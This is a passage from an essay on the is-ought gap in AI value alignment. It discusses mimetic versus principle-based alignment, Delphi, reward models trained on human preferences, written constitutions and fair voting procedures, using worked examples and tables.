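In one example from Balagopalan and colleagues, a block of flats bans aggressive dogs. Some people said whether a dog in a picture looked aggressive, without knowing about the ban, while others read the ban and said whether the dog broke it. The factual labels implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly. Balagopalan and colleagues also trained models on each kind of label, and report that factual labels add notable error when a model is used to make normative judgements.

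This is surprising, because an "ought" relative to a rule should follow from the rule and the facts. Perhaps people want clearer signs of aggression before they call a dog aggressive if they know their answer will count against the dog and its owner. If so, "aggressive" has a stricter meaning in the ban than in a description. A programmer who ignores this difference would then apply a harsher rule than people have in mind.

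When asked what is usual, a language model may return something closer to an ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues tested this in three settings in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024). They report that models' answers shift from what is statistically likely towards what is ideal under some system of values, both for familiar concepts and for new ones learned from the prompt. For example, a model with this bias might estimate that people watch three hours of television a day when its training data suggest four. The models' bias didn't always match that of human participants, so we can't assume that a model's answers about what is normal will match ours.

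The bias matters because some researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents. But the shift might occur just because models are bad at drawing random samples of any kind. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, had to draw numbers from a standard bell curve. Its answers didn't fit the curve, even when it could see all its earlier ones. No number on a bell curve is better than another, so an ideal can't explain that failure. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes such failures to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

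Poor sampling explains why answers miss the true distribution, but not why they miss toward the ideal. The method of the stagnar experiment can separate the two explanations. A researcher can describe a new concept to a model, keep the frequencies the same and change only which value is best. If the answers move with the best value, poor sampling can't be the whole explanation.

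## Training AI on human judgements and preferences, since 2018

A programmer who has collected people's opinions still has to decide what a machine should do with them. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue that designers who build machines to copy people are wrongly deriving "ought" from "is". This is easy to do because, as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, "values" can mean either what people in fact value or the principles they ought to follow. Watching people can show us what they value but not, by itself, which principles they ought to follow.

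### Copying people

Kim and colleagues call a system "mimetic" if it imitates what people do, choose or say about values. For example, a designer could program a machine to be honest except in a few well-known cases, such as when a madman with a gun asks where your spouse is. Or she could make it only as honest as the average person. The second machine is mimetic, and its designer seems to rely on an argument like this:

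1. Few people tell the truth.
2. So it is ethical not to tell the truth.

Their best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began to write similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Tay is a good example of bad training data, but it doesn't illustrate the fallacy well, because a machine that copies people doesn't infer anything and Microsoft evidently didn't conclude that whatever Twitter users wrote was right. Designers derive "ought" from "is" only when they take a machine's resemblance to people as proof that it behaves well.

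They could make the inference valid by adding a bridge premise:

1. People value a certain thing.
2. Machines ought to have our values.
3. So machines ought to value that thing.

Kim and colleagues accept the logic but reject the second line, for two reasons. First, most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. Second, the premise is self-defeating, because people know they will observe both good and bad values in others and don't want to have them all. Kim and colleagues later called the premise "unacceptable on its face" and added that some societies have practised and condoned slavery.

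The point about cheating is weaker than it looks because it concerns what people do, and many people who cheat think cheating is wrong. A machine could therefore share their values without copying their conduct. Slavery is a better example because many people who practised it also approved of it. The second reason is an argument against copying every value we find, but not against a narrower premise, such as "machines ought to have the values that people would keep after hearing the objections to those values".

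Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, add a third objection by asking what facts could justify the premise that machines ought to imitate us. If Hume's law is right, no facts alone could justify it, but the same is true of the paper's own principles. "Machines ought to have our values" is a bad premise because it is false, not because it is normative.

### Test propositions

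Their alternative is to start from a moral principle and use data only to find out whether the principle permits an action. The principle implies a "test proposition", a claim about the world that must be true for the action to be ethical.

One of their three principles is generalisation. Someone who acts for certain reasons must be able to believe, rationally, that everyone with those reasons could act in the same way while the reasons still applied. If C stands for her reasons and A for her action, the test proposition is:

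She can rationally believe it is possible that (everyone for whom C holds does A, and C holds for her, and she does A).

Suppose that an ambulance driver uses his siren and lights whenever they will get him to his destination sooner, even if he is only returning to the garage. Kim and colleagues assess this plan as follows:

1. His reason for using the siren is that it will get him there sooner.
2. By the generalisation principle, his plan is ethical only if he can rationally believe that sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip.
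3. If ambulances did that, most other drivers would learn to ignore sirens.
4. So sirens would no longer save time, and he can't rationally believe that they would.
5. So his plan is unethical.

Only the third line needs data. Researchers might ask motorists how they would react to constant sirens, but they wouldn't ask them whether the driver is doing wrong. If the ambulance drives itself, the same test applies to the person who designs its software.

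People's expectations can matter too. In some places, drivers consider it wrong to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic. In others, they do it all the time, and drivers on the main road expect it and make room. Under another of the three principles, a driver should choose the action that she can rationally believe will do the most good overall, as long as it meets the other two. By that principle, she ought to wait where nobody expects her to pull out, because otherwise she might cause an accident. As in Lewis's example of the two drivers, the custom matters because it affects which manoeuvre is dangerous.

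A familiar weakness of the generalisation test is that the result depends on how we describe the plan. "Use the siren when a patient may die" passes, as it should. But a driver might claim that he is using the siren because he is late for lunch on his birthday. Sirens would still work if ambulances used them only for birthday lunches, so his plan would pass too. Kim and colleagues answer that the plan must state the most general conditions that the driver takes to justify the action. This rules out the birthday plan for a driver who would use the siren whenever he was late for anything, but not for one who sincerely thinks birthdays are special.

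They also say that they don't defend their principles in the paper. Hume asked writers on morals to explain the step to "ought" and to give a reason for it, and the paper only explains it. Their method also requires the part of a machine that makes moral decisions to consist of explicit if-then rules. That suits some of the software in a self-driving car better than it suits a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

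### Whose behaviour should count?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concludes that designers can't avoid moral judgement by choosing good examples for AI instead of principles. If a machine imitates a moral expert, somebody has to decide who the expert is. If it learns from the behaviour of a great many people, somebody has to decide whether to leave out sociopaths. If designers let simulated agents compete and keep the ones that seem most moral, somebody has to decide what makes one agent more moral than another. Gabriel also concludes that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people may be mistaken.

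In 2018 Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This was polite and useful because the pedestrians it copied were well behaved. Kim and colleagues remark that on a crowded New York street it might have become a "demon wheelchair" that had learned to jostle people.

The same issue arises with the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. It collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. Its designers could say that cars trained on the answers would not learn racial prejudice, because the dilemmas never mention race. Kim and colleagues reply that leaving race out was itself an ethical choice. They think the resulting scheme is bad anthropology, because it omits a real feature of many cultures, and bad ethics, because nobody has assessed the other preferences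 it includes. This is a little harsh, since leaving race out was surely right, and the designers could defend it by saying that a person's race has no bearing on whether a car should spare her. But that defence is a moral argument, which they couldn't have found in the responses.

One research project trained a program on the judgements of professional ethicists, who might judge better than most people. Kim and colleagues object that we can't tell whether ethicists tend to be right unless we have some other way to find out what is right, a problem that the railway passengers' opinions raised too. They also cite experiments in which ethicists' intuitions were much like everyone else's.

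### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced Delphi, the most ambitious attempt to teach a machine morality from ordinary people's opinions. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements that crowdworkers made about everyday situations. A user types in an act and Delphi outputs a short verdict. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It also labels mowing the lawn late at night rude, unless you live in the middle of nowhere.

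On situations it had not seen in training, Delphi's verdicts agreed with the crowd's 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then one of the best language models. This agreement was counted as accuracy, so if the crowd were wrong about some kind of act, a correct verdict from Delphi would be marked as an error.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the project, makes a similar criticism. If the model has learned its task well, we can expect its verdicts to resemble a poll of the people who supplied the data, but that gives us no reason to expect it to do more than mimic those people, or to have the general sense of ethics that its name suggests.

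In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as a *descriptive* model that predicts people's moral judgements. They compare it to a method the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in many people's considered opinions. Rawls later added that we must also work from principles of justice and sometimes reject a popular belief that conflicts with them. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step in the part that starts from people's opinions. They also argue that AI systems already screen job applicants and drive cars, so leaving them without any moral training isn't a neutral choice.

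This defence works if users read each verdict as "most of these crowdworkers would call this wrong", which is descriptive and often true. But Delphi's answer is "It's wrong", without the "according to the locals" that Searle's anthropologist would add. Some of its other verdicts are ambiguous, such as "It's expected" for mowing the lawn in the daytime, which could be a prediction or a demand.

The defence is harder to maintain when researchers use Delphi to guide other machines, as they have done to steer game-playing agents towards socially acceptable behaviour and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Anyone who uses its predictions this way assumes that machines ought, at least roughly, to act as the crowd would approve. That assumption may be sensible for a lawnmower, but Jiang and colleagues evidently don't accept it without limit. They also probed Delphi with the Universal Declaration of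 Human Rights and tried to fortify it against social biases, which meant treating some answers as wrong for reasons other than a poor match with the crowd.

### What 70 per cent means

Companies that train chatbots have mostly relied on comparisons instead of verdicts. Their method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a language model trained to predict text. The companies show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

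The scores usually come from the noisy-choice formula that described the woman in the café, with β set at 1. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then:

share of raters who choose A = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−d)]

Suppose a widow asks a chatbot whether her dead husband can hear her when she talks to him. Answer A says that he can. Answer B says gently that nobody knows. If 70 per cent of raters choose A, then d is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. But this could come about in two very different ways:

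| | Every rater is unsure | Raters firmly disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **How they choose** | Each picks A 7 times in 10 | 70 in 100 always pick A and 30 always pick B |
| **Share of choices for A** | 70% | 70% |
| **Fitted difference in score** | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Chance that a rater picks the same answer if asked again** | 58% | 100% |

The difference matters because training pushes the language model towards A for everyone. This does little harm if the raters are unsure, but if they firmly disagree, nearly a third of them will keep getting an answer they reject, perhaps because they think it dishonest.

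We could tell the two cases apart by asking each rater twice. If an unsure rater's answers are independent, she picks A both times with probability 0.49 and B both times with probability 0.09, so she gives the same answer twice 58 per cent of the time, as in the table. This is an identification problem that the right data would solve. Some other identification problems are harder, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer what people want from their choices without assumptions about how they choose.

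However, we can't infer from either reading of the 70 per cent which answer the widow ought to get. If all the raters firmly preferred A, telling a grieving woman something that nobody knows could still be wrong, or it could be a harmless kindness. We would have to argue about that, and the raters' reasons would be more useful than how many of them preferred A.

A comparison between two answers doesn't record the rater's reasons or how strongly she holds her view. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied a survey in which 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49 per cent, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. But those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and others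 unpopular views. People also disagreed about whether a chatbot should seem human and whether it should have guardrails. Many distinguished what it should do by default from what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers can't express.

These figures are rough, because the answers were only about 40 words long on average and two people who classified the same answers agreed only moderately. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that since chatbots still state falsehoods, current training must be failing to identify what people want. That doesn't follow, because developers may know that people want accurate answers but not yet know how to build a model that always gives them.

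### Would more data help?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no amount of data about behaviour can tell a machine what it ought to value, because what people choose is logically distinct from what they ought to choose. The record of a rater's choice is the same whether she is expressing a deep conviction or a passing whim, going along with others, misreading the question, or trying to influence future models.

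This conflates two questions that preference data raise. The first is whether a rater was sincere or had misread the question. More data often helps answer that, and we could ask her to explain or show her the pair again tomorrow. The second is what the machine ought to do, and Spizzirri is right about that one. Even if we knew every rater's reasons perfectly, we would still need another premise to derive the machine's obligations from them.

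He considers the reply that we can assume a moral framework and use data to fill in the details, and says that this only moves the gap. But it moves the gap into a premise that people can inspect and argue about. No one can do more than that about Hume's law, so his point is hardly an objection to training a machine on preferences in particular.

The is-ought gap is one part of Spizzirri's trap. He adds Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single score can rank every outcome. He also argues that any fixed statement of values will become outdated as AI changes the world. For example, developers who train an assistant to obtain consent may mean that the user has to approve a plan explicitly. Years later, a user may approve whatever the assistant suggests because she trusts it like a friend, and the assistant encouraged that trust because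 trusting users are easier to help. She has still consented in the original sense, but her consent no longer ensures what the developers cared about.

This last worry is a good reason to keep revising a machine's values. Spizzirri thinks that occasional retraining isn't enough, and that a machine should form its values through continuous interaction with people. But interaction might make a machine's values worse as easily as better, and it quickly made Tay's worse. We would need a standard to tell which had happened, and the interaction itself wouldn't supply one. His remedy therefore needs a bridge premise as much as the methods he criticises do.

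### Roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their roles instead of with preferences. They think everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. Many systems would exist, with different standards, since a general assistant does a different job from a tutor or a medical adviser.

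This is a better way to approach the widow's question. A chatbot run by her church might properly tell her that her husband can hear her, since she knows what the church teaches and has come to it for that, but a chatbot that people use as an encyclopaedia should not. A rater who sees only the two answers, and isn't told the chatbot's role, can't make this distinction. The rater may also answer the wrong question, such as which reply she would like to receive herself.

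A role on its own gives only an "ought" that applies within a practice, like the one that Foot's club secretary stated. Some roles shouldn't exist at all, and a machine that met every standard for an efficient blackmailer would be no morally better for it. In this proposal, the moral obligation has to come from the agreement of the people affected. That is a stronger basis than the role itself, because a blackmailer's victims would not agree to his standards.

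It is much less clear what to do when people can't agree or can't take part. Parents who bound their daughters' feet might have negotiated a standard that suited every adult in the village. Someone would have had to insist that the girls had a stake and speak for them, and the case for doing so is a moral one. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also notes that participation puts the burden on communities to work out and state their values. Those with good institutions for public discussion will find this easier, so the results may favour them.

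### Thick values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that machines should represent the reasons behind a preference. A ranking of preferences without those reasons treats an addict's craving the same as a parent's love. It also can't show why rejecting slavery was an improvement, because a change in moral view is recorded in the same way as a change of taste.

They propose "thick" models of value, which put limits on what can count as a value without laying down which values people should have. They describe four ways to do this:

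- Require a value to concern what it is to live well. Acquiring wealth would not count, since people want money for the sake of other things.
- Require a connection with real practices, for example that a community accepts the norm or that it came from people facing actual moral situations.
- Test whether the value has some basic fitness, such as staying useful from many points of view or being something people could justify to one another.
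- Require a new value to improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an oversight in it.

In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Someone might say that she would look for kind and supportive words, which people on both sides of the abortion debate can agree with. Asking only for preferences or principles might instead produce a ranking of outcomes or a slogan like "pro-life".

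Finding such agreement is useful, but the chatbot still has to say something to the girl, and two people who both want it to be kind may disagree about what kindness requires.

Edelman and colleagues compare their four limits to a grammar, which lets speakers say whatever they like. The comparison fits some of the limits better than others. For example, a father judging his daughter's fiancé may care about racial purity for its own sake and think it part of living well. The first limit, which is the most like grammar, allows this value. The third would exclude it because the father couldn't justify it to the fiancé. That limit applies a moral principle close to Scanlon's test of what others could reasonably reject. The principle is a good one, but it isn't neutral between values.

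### Written constitutions

Some developers state their normative premises in plain language. In Constitutional AI, a method that researchers at Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Critics can't accuse these designers of deriving an "ought" from an "is" without saying so, and they can quote the premise they object to.

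The principles often refer to facts about what people think. Anthropic's early list drew on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, among other sources. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote one principle, which tells the model to choose the reply that a non-Western audience is least likely to view as harmful or offensive. With two possible replies, the argument runs:

1. Such an audience is less likely to find the first reply offensive than the second.
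2. The model ought to choose the reply that such an audience is least likely to find offensive.
3. So the model ought to choose the first reply.

This argument is valid, and only its first line concerns people's opinions. The second line is a reasonable rule for small talk. But it resembles the premise that a newcomer ought to do whatever nine in ten passengers do, because it makes no allowance for audiences that take offence at the wrong things. An accurate account of a massacre may offend the descendants of those who carried it out. The list presumably includes other principles for such cases, but then somebody has to decide which takes priority.

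Spizzirri says that telling a model to be both helpful and harmless states a conflict, which training then settles in a way nobody can see. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. "Be helpful" might mean giving him the answers, explaining the ideas, or refusing so that he learns. The developers could add a rule about exams, but there will always be cases they haven't thought of. Judges in court face the same problem, though they have precedents and must usually publish their reasons.

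Spizzirri also argues that the model learns only which answers its trainers classify as compliant, and doesn't grasp what the principles mean. He calls this distance "the entire is-ought gap", but it seems to be a different gap. A motorist may stop at red lights without understanding why the law requires it, and her ignorance has no bearing on whether the law is justified. Whether a model understands its constitution is a question about the model, and the answer is important for predicting what it will do in a new situation.

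### What justifies a fair procedure?

Who should write the constitution? Gabriel thinks we shouldn't try to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found it, other reasonable people would disagree, and she would be imposing her views on them. He thinks we should look instead for a fair way to choose principles. The argument would then run:

1. A fair procedure chose these principles for this machine.
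2. A machine ought to follow the principles that a fair procedure chooses for it.
3. So this machine ought to follow these principles.

The second line is the bridge premise. The first is partly normative, because "fair" is a normative word. We can observe that people voted, but we need a further argument to show that the vote was fair.

Gabriel discusses three kinds of procedure. The first looks for principles that people with different outlooks already share, and he thinks human rights are the best candidate. He reports a study of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI that found some convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But companies had written more of the guidelines than any other group, Africa and South America were poorly represented, and people interpreted the principles differently. He also argues that agreement within a society is not always enough, since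 oppressive practices can have wide support.

The second approach is to ask what people would choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. Nobody has made this agreement, so it can't bind people as a promise does. Its authority depends on the claim that this ignorance makes the choice fair.

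The third procedure combines people's actual views, for instance by voting. The difficulty is that there are many ways to count votes. Suppose that 100 parents rank three rules for how a school's chatbot should treat questions about homework:

| Parents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **45** | Refuse | Explain | Give answers |
| **40** | Give answers | Explain | Refuse |
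| **15** | Explain | Give answers | Refuse |

If the rule with the most first choices wins, the chatbot refuses, because 45 parents put "refuse" first, 40 "give answers" and 15 "explain". If the top two go to a second round, "give answers" wins by 55 to 45, because the 15 parents who put "explain" first prefer giving answers to refusing. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, a method called the Borda count, "explain" wins with 115 points, ahead of "give answers" with 95 and "refuse" with 90. Kim and colleagues describe a proposal to use the Borda count on the Moral Machine responses. They accept that the premise "the option with the highest points is the right thing to do" makes the argument valid, but they doubt that the premise is true.

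All three results describe the same parents accurately. Asking the parents which method to use wouldn't settle the choice, because we would need a method to count those votes too. Spizzirri makes a similar objection to philosophers who hold that moral truths come from the right procedure of reasoning. They disagree about which procedure is right, and we can't find out from data about behaviour.

Gabriel's approach can address the is-ought gap because it starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. A survey couldn't establish this, and someone who rejects it has no reason to accept the procedure. But every argument for an "ought" has to start from some normative premise, and many people who disagree about abortion or religion accept this one. It also gives the losers of a vote a reason to accept the result, because the procedure counted them equally. The premise "machines ought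 to have our values" gives them no such reason, and neither does a score that averages out their opinions.

The premise also limits what a procedure may decide. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1838, which voted 77 to 45 to take the vote away from black men. This vote was unfair because it left out the people it affected. But black men were a small minority in the state, and they would probably have lost even if everyone had voted. To explain why that result would still have been wrong, we have to say that some things are not for a majority to decide. If people's equal standing is what makes a vote fair, a majority can't fairly use a vote to abolish that standing.
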